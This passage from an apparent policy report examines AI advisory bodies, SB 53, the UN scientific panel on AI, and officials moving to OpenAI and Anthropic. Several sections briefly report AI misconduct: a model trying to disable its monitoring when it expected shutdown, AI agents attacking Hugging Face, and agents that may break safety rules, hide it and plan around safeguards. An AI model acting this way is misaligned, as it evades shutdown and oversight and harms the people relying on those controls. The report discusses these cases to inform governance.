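Speed is the clearest advantage. The accord went from a dinner conversation to a signed text in about a week, while the French commission took six months and the American security commission more than two years. When models improve every few months, late advice may describe systems no longer in use. But the accord was quick partly because it contained so little, and a week would not have been long enough to negotiate penalties.

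Company chiefs can also commit their companies. Zuckerberg can order an outside audit at Meta, which a professor could only recommend. The safety board used this authority when it asked chiefs to help write guidance for their own firms. This authority is a good reason to negotiate with chiefs but a weaker one for making them advisers, because the government could hear independent advice first and then ask the chiefs to accept it.

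Their technical knowledge varies. The National Academy of Engineering's *NAE Members Appointed to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) lists Brin, Huang and Su as members of the academy, an honour awarded by other engineers. Su, DeWitte and Mumgaard have doctorates from MIT. Laura Greene, a physicist who served on Biden's council, called Martinis and Su "outstanding". Few people know more than Huang and Su about the chips and data centres behind AI, and that knowledge would be valuable if the government wanted to track who is training large models. The council has no obvious authority on engineered viruses or on how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities.

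The executives hardly needed a seat to get access to officials. The Revolving Door Project quotes Huang telling the podcaster Joe Rogan that administration officials were "always available" when he called. A council is an improvement on private phone calls, at least if it holds public meetings and issues written reports.

The main objection to having company chiefs as advisers is what they stand to lose. Rules that slowed the training of frontier models would cut sales at Nvidia, AMD, Dell and Oracle, and would constrain Meta and Google directly. The executives' incentives vary by subject, however. Hackers who use AI will attack Oracle's and Google's networks along with everyone else's, so those companies' executives have good reason to take cybersecurity seriously. Their interests conflict most with the public's on model control, where the remedy might be to build less or build more slowly.

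Nguyen accepts that an industry can help regulate itself but thinks "No one will trust the six AI companies" if they alone define safety. He expects they would measure only whether AI can develop itself, how capable it is in fields such as hacking and biology, and how controllable it is. National security officials and civil society groups would add other concerns, such as leaks of classified or personal information. Companies left to themselves might therefore neglect ordinary harms more than catastrophic ones, the opposite of what many critics of industry advice assume.

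FINRA has thousands of member firms and a board with directors who represent the public, so a few large firms cannot easily control it. An AI body would begin with six firms, so Nguyen wants banks, health companies, government laboratories and public-interest groups to have a formal role in it, with the right to complain publicly or to a government overseer if the AI companies ignore them.

### Baird's proposal for a mixed commission

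Eight days after the force's first meeting, Zoë Baird, a former adviser to Biden's commerce secretary, argued that Congress should set up its own body. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a bipartisan commission that would include leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, public-interest groups, independent experts and companies, "including but not limited to AI developers". The commission would deliver its first report within six months. Baird would require government safety reviews and place independent reviewers inside companies without waiting for that report.

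Baird wants the commission to answer four questions:

- What should the federal government do about AI risk, and what abilities does it need to build?
- What are the responsibilities of those who develop and deploy AI, and how should the government enforce them?
- How should companies, agencies and allies share information about risks?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

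These are better questions for an advisory body than most that governments have asked. The second assumes enforcement, which neither the accord nor the force's first meeting addressed. Baird thinks the industry's own warnings should end the debate about whether government needs to act. That goes too far, because a company can warn of a real danger and still want rules that hurt its competitors. This is a reason to include people on the commission who can distinguish real dangers from a company's interest in the rules it proposes.

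The precedents Baird cites suggest that commissions can give sound advice. After the Cold War, a commission on the intelligence agencies recommended that they focus more on threats such as terrorism, years before most Americans saw the danger. Baird, as chief executive of the Markle Foundation, helped lead a task force that the foundation set up after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Within six months, the task force produced a plan for agencies to share intelligence, and the official 9/11 Commission absorbed its ideas over the following 20 months.

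They are less encouraging about speed, because the quick body in that story was private and did not have to wait for Congress. The nearest precedent on AI is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, another bipartisan body that mixed executives with outsiders. Baird does not say how many seats companies should get, who would choose the members or what they would have to disclose, and those details mattered a great deal on the earlier commission. She wants Congress to be ready to legislate by spring, but the security commission did not hold its first meeting until seven months after the president's signature.

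## Two expert-led bodies: California's working group and the UN scientific panel

Researchers led two other advisory bodies, one for the state of California and one for the United Nations. Neither is national, but they help show what changes when company chiefs are not in charge. The comparison is imperfect because executives with the same task and evidence might also have written more about danger. California's governor wanted to know how to put guardrails on AI, whereas France's prime minister had wanted to lead a revolution in it. The UN panel published its most detailed warning after AI agents had attacked Hugging Face.

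### A veto and a working group

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut the models down, and let outsiders audit their safeguards. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill did not draw on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He asked three people for a report based on such an analysis.

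The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models had three leaders: Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs an AI institute at Stanford; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court who was then running the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Another 20 scholars, nearly all from the same three institutions, helped write the report or advised on it. None of the 23 listed a company as an employer.

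Li is harder to classify. Her main job was at Stanford, but she had co-founded an AI start-up in 2024, so she was not an independent expert either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives each contributor's institution, but its contents page lists no declaration of interests. Readers had to find out about Li's company themselves, just as readers of the French report had to look up where its members worked.

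### Evidence before the harm

The French commission had set extinction aside as hypothetical, and the US National AI Advisory Committee had called the evidence for catastrophe largely speculative. The California group asked what a government should do while the evidence is still thin. It started from what Bengio's international report calls an "evidence dilemma", in which a government may waste effort on a risk that never arrives if it acts early, but may have no time left to respond if it waits.

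The group said policymakers should count well-founded predictions as evidence, including those based on simulations, tests that try to make a model misbehave, and comparisons with earlier technologies. It said they should also pass laws that generate better evidence, for instance by making companies publish what they know.

California's working group based most of its argument on three historical cases. In 1988 a student released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. He could not stop it, and it compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Researchers had warned 12 years earlier how hard it was to secure existing operating systems. Tobacco companies confirmed in private that smoking was harmful while paying for public statements that stressed doubt. ExxonMobil's scientists forecast global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company called such forecasts speculative. The group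 concluded that governments should use companies' knowledge but have outsiders check it, which it called "trust but verify".

These cases support disclosure well, because disclosure is useful whether or not the feared harm arrives. They give much weaker support for believing any particular forecast, because the danger turned out to be real in all three and in the group's shorter examples of pesticides, building codes and seat belts. A fairer sample would have included alarms that came to nothing, such as the ones Jensen Huang has listed. The group also wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage. That is true, but physicists have a well-tested theory of explosions, and nobody has a comparable theory of when an AI system will escape control.

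### What the report said about catastrophe

Bommasani and colleagues sorted risks by the strength of the evidence. Scams, bias and privacy violations were already well established. The evidence for AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was "unclear but growing", and experts looking at the same evidence disagreed about whether society-wide harm was decades or months away. The group gave no probability of its own. It advised officials to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines. The French commission had used the same test for weapons and found no added danger.

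The group added new evidence between its March 2025 draft and its final report of June 17. OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards on a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In one test, an OpenAI model that expected to be shut down tried to disable its monitoring 5% of the time. The group thought the deceptive behaviour it described was unlikely to pose an immediate risk but might foreshadow a later one.

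Much of this evidence came from the developers, so at this stage the group mostly took it on trust and had little means to verify it. The group still drew a firmer conclusion than the French commission, writing that if the people who fear the most extreme risks are right, the costs of inaction are "extremely high", and the opportunity to act may not last.

### Sixty comments without names

Twenty-four outside experts reviewed the draft, including both Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton professor whose work the national committee had cited when it called the evidence speculative. The public then had three weeks to comment, and the group received more than 60 submissions. Academics, companies and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of them.

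The final report summarises the criticisms and lists what the group changed, which is more than Canada's government did for its task force. Some commenters objected to the comparison with tobacco and oil companies, saying that AI companies publish safety reports and are more cooperative than those companies were. The group kept the comparison but said it was not attributing the same motives to AI companies. Others disagreed about whether a law should use computing power to decide which models it covers, and the group strengthened its warning against relying on that measure alone.

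But it had promised not to attribute comments to individuals, so nobody can tell from the report which changes companies asked for. Naming organisations but not people would have preserved most of the privacy and provided most of the missing information.

### From the report to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, tried again with SB 53. According to LegiPlex's summary, an early version did little more than state that the legislature intended to act and might use the group's findings. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), credits the group with "sound principles for policy". Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. In the announcement, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the group's three leaders jointly welcomed the law as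 a move towards the principles in their report.

The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm from a model that helps make weapons of mass destruction, carries out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

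| Group's theme | Bill in July 2025, with committee amendments | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety practices | Required | Required, with redactions allowed |
| Risks from models used inside the company | Publish assessments | Send confidential summaries to the state's emergency office |
| Independent assessment | Annual audits from 2030 | No audits; companies describe how they use outside assessors |
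| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Only employees who work on the most serious safety risks |
| Incident reports | Cover loss of control that causes death, injury or financial damage | Cover loss of control only if it causes death or injury |

In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in a second analysis, also titled *SB 53*, that legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Two technology business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

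SB 53 kept much more of the group's advice on trusting companies than of its advice on checking them. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the state has no systematic way to find out whether companies comply and has to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

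Under the narrower rule on incidents, the attack on Hugging Face by AI agents would not count as a reportable loss of control, because it hurt nobody. OpenAI might still have to report it under a separate category for models that deceive their developer.

The California group's advice led to law at least as clearly as that of any national body described so far, but the group doesn't deserve all the credit. SB 1047 already contained stronger versions of several of these measures, and the largest companies had voluntarily promised some of them. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls the new law a "weaker sequel". The group may have had its greatest influence on Newsom, who had rejected one safety bill for lack of analysis and could now sign another that cited the analysis he had requested.

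### Cuéllar's move to Anthropic

On January 21, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Cuéllar had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to help the company keep to its public mission. This was seven months after the California report and less than four months after he welcomed SB 53. He was still president of Carnegie but planned to leave in July. On August 4 the company named him its first chief global affairs officer, reporting to its president, Daniela Amodei (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). He left the trust to take the job.

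Daniela Amodei said she could not think of anyone better prepared to work with governments and community groups. Cuéllar said democracies had to set the terms for AI and that there was "no more consequential place" to work on this than Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* suggests a more immediate reason for the hire: Anthropic's disputes with the US government over a Pentagon blacklisting and export controls.

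Cuéllar's appointment seems to have attracted little criticism. When Penfrat complained in September about the revolving door, he was criticizing Matt Clifford, and the report he quoted mentioned Cuéllar only as Clifford's new superior.

There is no evidence that Cuéllar had any tie to Anthropic while he led the working group, so he counts as an independent expert for that period. The report called for outside checks that Anthropic would also have had to accept, so it doesn't seem written to favour the company.

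But Anthropic did benefit from the law that followed. Senator Scott Wiener's office described SB 53 as turning companies' voluntary commitments into "a level playing field", which suits a company that had already spent money on them. Anthropic also listed the California group among Cuéllar's qualifications when it hired him. Officials who remember him as the neutral co-author of California's report will now deal with him as the company's chief advocate, possibly on the same questions.

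### How the UN chose its panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. The Secretary-General drew up the list from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, co-chair the panel. It is led by experts but is not purely academic, since some members have private-sector backgrounds.

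The founding resolution left the panel's working rules open. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for vague ones. On the UN's climate panel, by contrast, all member states decide on the conflict-of-interest policy together. The lack of detailed rules for the AI panel caused trouble as soon as the Assembly appointed its members. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia.

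*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) examines what the panel had disclosed by July. The panel named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It did not disclose the amounts or conditions of the funding, and it published no declarations of members' interests. Members may have declared their interests privately, but outsiders cannot check that.

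Other scientific bodies offer several models for handling experts' interests. The European Medicines Agency puts individual experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The climate panel keeps its members' forms confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish itemised declarations and adopt recusal rules.

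An earlier proposal, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), recommended a separate advisory council for companies and a limit of three experts with industry ties in each working group. The UN now has a looser version of that separation. Common Dreams reported that the UN and its telecommunications agency were convening another commission full of technology executives, co-chaired by the head of Salesforce. Its members include Andy Jassy of Amazon and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had each served on an American advisory body.

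### What the panel said about losing control

In its preliminary report, released on July 1, 2026, the panel warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's abilities. Its first single-subject brief, released on September 21, covered the attack on Hugging Face. In the United Nations' press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three came together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory".

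The panel offered two possible explanations for the attack. The simpler is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious is that the way companies now train agents can give them goals nobody intended, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide it. Better security would help in either case, but in the second it might fail once agents understand the safeguards well enough to plan around them.

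The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. The French commission had come close to treating it that way. The press release is worded less carefully in places, as when it says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That is a large claim to base mainly on one incident, even with wider research behind it.

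Tucker and colleagues raised a related problem with the preliminary report. The panel had warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relied heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, an article on the personal blog flyingpenguin, traces the claims about Anthropic's Mythos model to two of the company's pages and a post by one of its partners. The California group had used companies' evidence in much the same way. Appointing different academics cannot solve this, because only the companies have full access to their models.

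### The allegations about donors

On September 25, four days after the brief came out, the British news outlet Byline Times published an investigation of the panel, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026). It alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies whose work the panel had assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, but acknowledging that someone has a competing interest does not mean accepting that the interest changed a finding.

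The panel's disclosures are not enough to confirm or refute the allegation. They cover the panel's funding, but the allegation is about its ties to other donors, and there are no published declarations to check it against.

Other public records show one such tie. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists Bengio as co-president of LawZero, the non-profit he founded, but his entry doesn't name its funders. Press reports at LawZero's launch in June 2025 named donors including Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype; Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz; and a science foundation set up by Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the American security commission. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz and Schmidt also invested. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

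The allegation therefore fairly describes at least one co-chair's funding. The tie exists whether or not Bengio owns any part of these companies. A grant to his laboratory is a weaker interest than a salary or shares, but it should still be declared publicly.

The tie may not have affected the panel's work. A donor with a stake in Anthropic might welcome a report on an accident at OpenAI, but in the press release Bengio criticised the way AI agents "are currently trained", a criticism that applies to Anthropic as well. The other 39 members would also have had to agree to favour the donor.

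### Do people who warn of catastrophe have interests too?

Experts who warn of catastrophic risk have ties of their own, and grants are only one kind. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was a major funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose fellows worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. After Politico reported on the fellowships in October 2023, critics argued that they steered legislators towards distant dangers and away from present harms. Horizon replied that it did not direct its fellows' policy work. There are also career ties. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board and later took a job at Anthropic.

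Another criticism is that the warnings help the industry. In Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Eryk Salvaggio calls them "free advertising" because they publicize how powerful the latest product is. Arthur Mensch of Mistral made a similar complaint about Anthropic's "marketing of fear". A warning can still be true if it helps sales. The publicity may well explain why some companies tolerate or repeat the warnings, but it is a poor explanation of why Bengio issues them, since he has asked for regulation that would cost those companies money.

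Salvaggio also argues that focusing on what AI systems can do draws attention away from the people who build them that way. In its September brief, published after his article, the panel partly answers him by criticising training methods and the neglect of security, both of which are human choices.

People who warn of catastrophic risk can reply that donors usually fund people who already share their concerns, so a grant is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind for money. Some have also given up money or position to speak. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could talk freely about the risks, and Jacob Coxon left the industry altogether.

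These replies defend individual researchers better than they defend the field. Even if no grant changes a researcher's mind, grants affect how many people study each subject, and therefore whom a government finds when it looks for advisers. Tucker and colleagues make a similar point about the UN panel, without doubting its members' integrity. They note that its emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophe matches the research of some of its best-known members, and that the panel never explained how it chose its priorities. Industry money can shape a field in the same way, including through ties that academic authors do not disclose.

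Tucker and colleagues disclosed their interests under their article. Virginia Dignum had sat on the UN body that proposed the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, receives money from the Omidyar Network, whose fund also supports the panel. The panel's first full report is due in 2027, so its members have time to publish similar disclosures before governments have to decide how far to rely on the report.

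## US officials who moved to AI companies

Cédric O worked for an AI company while he was advising the French government, and Matt Clifford and Tino Cuéllar each joined one later. Many more people have moved from government work to AI companies in the United States, most of them officials who wrote or carried out policy rather than outside advisers. The table lists six of the best-documented cases, all at OpenAI or Anthropic.

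| Official | Government role | Left | New job | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean Ball | Senior AI adviser, White House science office | August 2025 | Head of Strategic Futures, OpenAI (July 2026) | 11 months |
| Dan Driscoll | Secretary of the Army | September 2026 | Senior counselor for national security modernization, OpenAI (November 2026) | 2 months |
| Thomas Lind | Head of policy, Office of the National Cyber Director | After mid-June 2026 | National security policy team, OpenAI (by early October 2026) | Under 4 months |
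| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, US AI Safety Institute | February 2025 | Head of beneficial deployments, Anthropic (2025) | A few months |
| Chris Liddell | Deputy White House chief of staff | January 2021 | Board member, Anthropic (February 2026) | 5 years |
| Sihao Huang | Leader of the AI team, White House science office | Unclear | Head of frontier compute strategy, Anthropic (September 2026) | Unclear |

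### What the law forbids

Section 207 of the criminal code, the main federal law on the subject, limits what former officials can do for a new employer, not which employer they can join. A guide for departing staff, the Department of Energy's *Introduction to the Primary Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2025), explains the rules in plain language:

1. **Lifetime ban.** Former employees may never contact federal officials on someone else's behalf about a "particular matter involving specific parties" that they worked on personally and substantially. Contracts, grants, investigations and lawsuits are typical examples.
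2. **Two-year ban.** The same limit applies for two years to matters that were pending under the person's responsibility in their last year, even if they never worked on them.
3. **One-year ban for senior officials.** People above a certain pay level may not contact their old agency on *any* official matter, including general policy. This is the usual cooling-off period.
4. **Two-year ban for the most senior.** The U.S. Code extends the cooling-off period to two years for the vice president, cabinet secretaries and top White House staff, and adds senior appointees in other agencies to the people they may not contact.

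The phrase "specific parties" matters most for AI policy because a regulation that covers a whole industry has none. An official who helped write such a regulation can therefore leave and comment on it for a new employer. Only senior officials have to wait before doing so, for one year or, if they held the most senior posts, two years.

A former official can break these rules without being a registered lobbyist, by communicating with officials or appearing before them with "intent to influence". The Department of Energy warns that passing on facts or sitting silently in a meeting can count. The rules apply even if the work is unpaid. Neither the lifetime ban nor the ordinary two-year ban covers contact with members of Congress or their staff.

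Behind-the-scenes advice is usually legal. A former official can tell a company whom to approach, what worries them and how to word the request, as long as nobody attributes the message to the former official. The federal regulations, reproduced by CustomsMobile, give an example of help that no longer counts as behind the scenes. A former employee with a small consulting firm writes a report for a client. She doesn't sign it, but her firm's name is on the cover and everyone in the field knows she wrote it. If the client submits the report to her old agency, that counts as her communicating with the agency. It is much harder to tell whether a particular member of a large AI company's policy team wrote a document.

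The Pentagon has a stricter rule, section 1045 of the defence act for 2018. It bans former officials from both "lobbying contacts" and behind-the-scenes "lobbying activities" for one or two years, depending on rank. Inside Political Law (2018) traces both terms to the law on registering lobbyists.

Presidents can also require appointees to sign an ethics pledge. Trump's appointees in 2017 promised not to lobby their agencies for five years, but he released them from the promise as he left office. Biden's pledge also limited some behind-the-scenes help with lobbying. Trump revoked it in January 2025 and began his second term without a replacement, so a pledge is a weak safeguard against moves made after a new president takes office.

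### Dean Ball and the AI Action Plan

Ball spent about four months at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In *Biography*, he calls himself the "primary staff drafter" of America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released on July 23, 2025. The Revolving Door Project, in a critical profile, also credits him with two executive orders, one to speed up permits for data centres and one to promote exports of American AI.

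He left in August and worked mainly at think tanks until OpenAI hired him. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* that he would start on July 6 and report to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. His new team would study the risks of frontier AI, its effects on jobs, and the relationship between AI laboratories, governments and society.

Ball called the frontier laboratory "a new kind of institution under the sun" and said he wanted to help shape it, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). Kwon said they would not always agree, "which is a good thing".

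The law restricts Ball very little. The Action Plan set policy for a whole industry, so the lifetime ban does not cover it, and the same is probably true of the two orders. If his pay made him a senior official, he could not contact the science office or the National Science Foundation, where he was also an adviser, until August 2026. By then he had been at OpenAI for only a few weeks. He can now lobby his former colleagues on general AI policy. They include Michael Kratsios, who brought him into government and now co-chairs the council that is writing the president's report on AI risk. There is no evidence that Ball has lobbied Kratsios about the report.

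The Revolving Door Project points out that Ball and OpenAI both opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill, and both want federal law to override state AI laws. But the fight over that bill took place in 2024, two years before OpenAI hired him, which suggests that the company chose someone who already agreed with it rather than paying someone to change his mind. The profile also describes the Action Plan almost entirely as deregulation. It omits the plan's instruction for the government's testing centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and its call for research on controlling AI systems.

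Since he moved, Ball has written about catastrophic risk in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), a blog post that he says gives only his own views. He argues that the largest long-run danger is concentration of power, because rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate with them, and AI could remove that need. He adds that people are right to worry about superintelligent AI outside human control, and cites the attack on Hugging Face by his employer's agents. But he wants collective action on severe risks to be "as narrow and modest as possible".

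In an October lecture covered in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies, and he urged the audience to reject it. A government adviser with these views would take loss of control seriously but still recommend very few laws.

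### Applying the rules to Dan Driscoll

Driscoll stepped down after 18 months as Army secretary, following reported clashes with the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. OpenAI announced his new job on November 2. He had pushed the Army to buy commercial software instead of commissioning its own, a policy that suits companies like OpenAI.

OpenAI hired former Army Secretary Driscoll two months after he resigned from the Pentagon (Rogelberg, 2026). Driscoll said he wanted to help the United States and its allies "put this technology to work responsibly". Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, had joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Rogelberg quotes Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, who thinks OpenAI is hiring prominent officials to strengthen its relationship with the government and its business with agencies.

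Driscoll's post-employment restrictions depend on his old pay grade. PolicyRisk's *Title 5, §5313* lists the Army secretary at Level II of the government's pay scale for top officials. Under section 207, Level II officials are "very senior" only if they worked in the president's executive office, so Driscoll is only "senior". The Pentagon's additional rule is stricter for him. DeLacy (2018) writes in *New Post-Employment Restrictions for Certain DoD Officials* that the one-year ban covers civilians at Levels IV and V. The two-year ban applies to higher ranks, which would include Driscoll.

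Suppose OpenAI wants to sell the Army an AI system for managing supplies:

- **Contacting the Army.** Driscoll can't approach his old department about the sale until September 2027.
- **Lobbying the Pentagon.** He can't lobby the Defense Department until about September 2028, or do preparatory work for colleagues who are lobbying it.
- **An existing contract.** If the deal was already pending while he ran the Army, he can't contact any federal agency about it for two years. If he worked on it personally and substantially, the ban is permanent.
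- **Improving the product.** He can probably tell OpenAI's engineers what a supply officer needs, so that they build something better.

The last two kinds of help are hard to tell apart from outside the company. OpenAI says Driscoll will help its teams understand the "operational needs" of national security institutions. That advice is probably legal if engineers use it to design software, but it may be banned lobbying if the sales team uses it to prepare a pitch to the Pentagon.

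For a year, he also can't help a foreign government influence American officials, which limits his work with allies. He could advise a European defence ministry on using OpenAI's models, but not help it persuade Washington to approve an export.

A separate procurement law restricts who may pay some former officials who handled contracts worth more than $10 million. No public evidence shows that this law applied to Driscoll or that he has broken any of the others. Federal ethics law requires officials to recuse themselves from matters affecting a company while they negotiate a job with it, as Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* explains. It is not known when Driscoll began talking to OpenAI.

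These rules mainly cover sales and access, so they would do little to keep Driscoll out of a debate on catastrophic risk. For example, he could draft OpenAI's position on whether companies must report dangerous incidents, and a colleague could take it to the Commerce Department the same day.

### From both administrations to Anthropic

Elizabeth Kelly is the clearest example of a safety official who joined a company her agency had dealt with. She was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 to test their models before release. She left government in February 2025 and joined Anthropic within months.

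An agreement with a named company involves specific parties. If Kelly worked on it personally, as she presumably did as director, the lifetime ban prevents her from ever representing Anthropic to the government about it. But the ban would not stop her from arguing that such testing should stay voluntary, or become compulsory, for every company. Her job at Anthropic was to promote beneficial uses of AI, not to continue her testing work.

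Joel Meyer held senior posts at the Department of Homeland Security, where he set up the department's first AI task force. He now runs Anthropic's work with federal civilian agencies. Anthropic also hired three former staff members of Biden's National Security Council: Tarun Chhabra, Benjamin Della Rocca and Kristine Lee.

Anthropic's hires annoyed Trump officials who worked on AI, Varnham O'Regan reports in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, was still using them against the company in March 2026, when he wrote: "And guess where those Biden AI staffers went to work" (quoted by MRC Free Speech America, 2026, a conservative site). An official's contacts can lose much of their value to a company, or even become a liability, when the other party takes power.

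Anthropic has since hired people from Trump's side. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026) reports that Chris Liddell joined Anthropic's board in February. He had coordinated policy at the White House in Trump's first term, after senior jobs at Microsoft and General Motors. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said his experience of governance and technology made him right for the board. Five years had passed since that term ended, so only the lifetime ban could still restrict him.

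Huang's move was more recent, and his old and new jobs are more alike. He coordinated policy on national security and semiconductors at the White House science office, and he leads strategy on computing power at Anthropic. If he counted as a senior official, he can't contact the science office for a year after leaving it, but he can still advise Anthropic on how officials think about chips.

Cailian Press's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026, in Chinese) discusses these hires in the context of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Michelle Nie Duncan, a researcher at a Washington think tank, told the agency that AI companies had learned from the dispute the value of good relations with the White House. She said officials accept the jobs because both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public, and because officials who want to shape how society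 governs AI may have more influence at an AI lab than in government.

### Counting the Biden officials

The largest public count comes from the Revolving Door Project, the campaign group that also criticised Trump's science council. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 senior officials who had gone to the AI industry when it launched on August 3. Nine days later, the group's newsletter, *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), put the total at over 100. OpenAI had hired 22, Anthropic 14 and Meta nine, and three had gone to Palantir, which supplies software to the military and immigration authorities, so about half of the people listed worked elsewhere.

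The group searched for former executive-branch staff who now worked for AI companies or sat on their boards. It judged seniority from job titles and the scope of each person's work, then checked careers against biographies and government records. It included companies that depend heavily on AI, along with chipmakers, investors, lobby groups and consultants with AI clients. This definition of industry is broader than the one this report uses to count commission members.

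The total shows that such moves are common, but not what share of officials make them. A president fills about 4,000 political posts, so 100 people would be roughly 2.5% of them, but the tracker also includes some career staff. The tracker does not compare AI companies with banks, law firms or universities, or with the companies that hired officials from earlier administrations. It also doesn't separate people who worked on AI safety from those who didn't. For example, one of the Meta employees listed came from the State Department and manages a child safety project.

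The Revolving Door Project has an openly political aim, which is to keep these people out of senior jobs in the next Democratic administration, especially in AI policy and procurement. InfluenceWatch, which a conservative group runs, describes the project as part of a left-of-centre research organisation. The project's politics explain why this tracker covers only Biden officials, though it also publishes a list of "AI Villains" in the Trump administration. The officials' careers are easy to check, but the project's claims about why companies hired them need more evidence.

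### What the moves could do to advice on catastrophe

Officials who hope for a job at an AI company might treat that company leniently while they are still in government. Recusal during job talks can't prevent this, because officials may start hoping for a job long before any talks begin. None of the cases here provides evidence that this happened. Ball held his views before he took his government job, and Driscoll has obvious military reasons to support commercial software. Testing the idea would require the dates when each person first discussed a job, which neither the companies nor the government publishes.

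An official hoping to work at Anthropic, which presents itself as the company most worried about catastrophe, might have reason to stress the danger. This incentive would be the opposite of the one critics usually describe, and it is equally unproven.

It is much clearer that companies want inside knowledge. OpenAI comes close to saying so in its description of Driscoll's job, and the Revolving Door Project names two OpenAI employees who came from the Commerce Department office that paid for new chip factories. A former safety official would know what government testers can detect, how few of them there are and which proposals divide them. That knowledge could help a company cooperate with the tests or argue against tougher ones. No public record shows any of these people using inside knowledge to weaken a safeguard against catastrophic risk.

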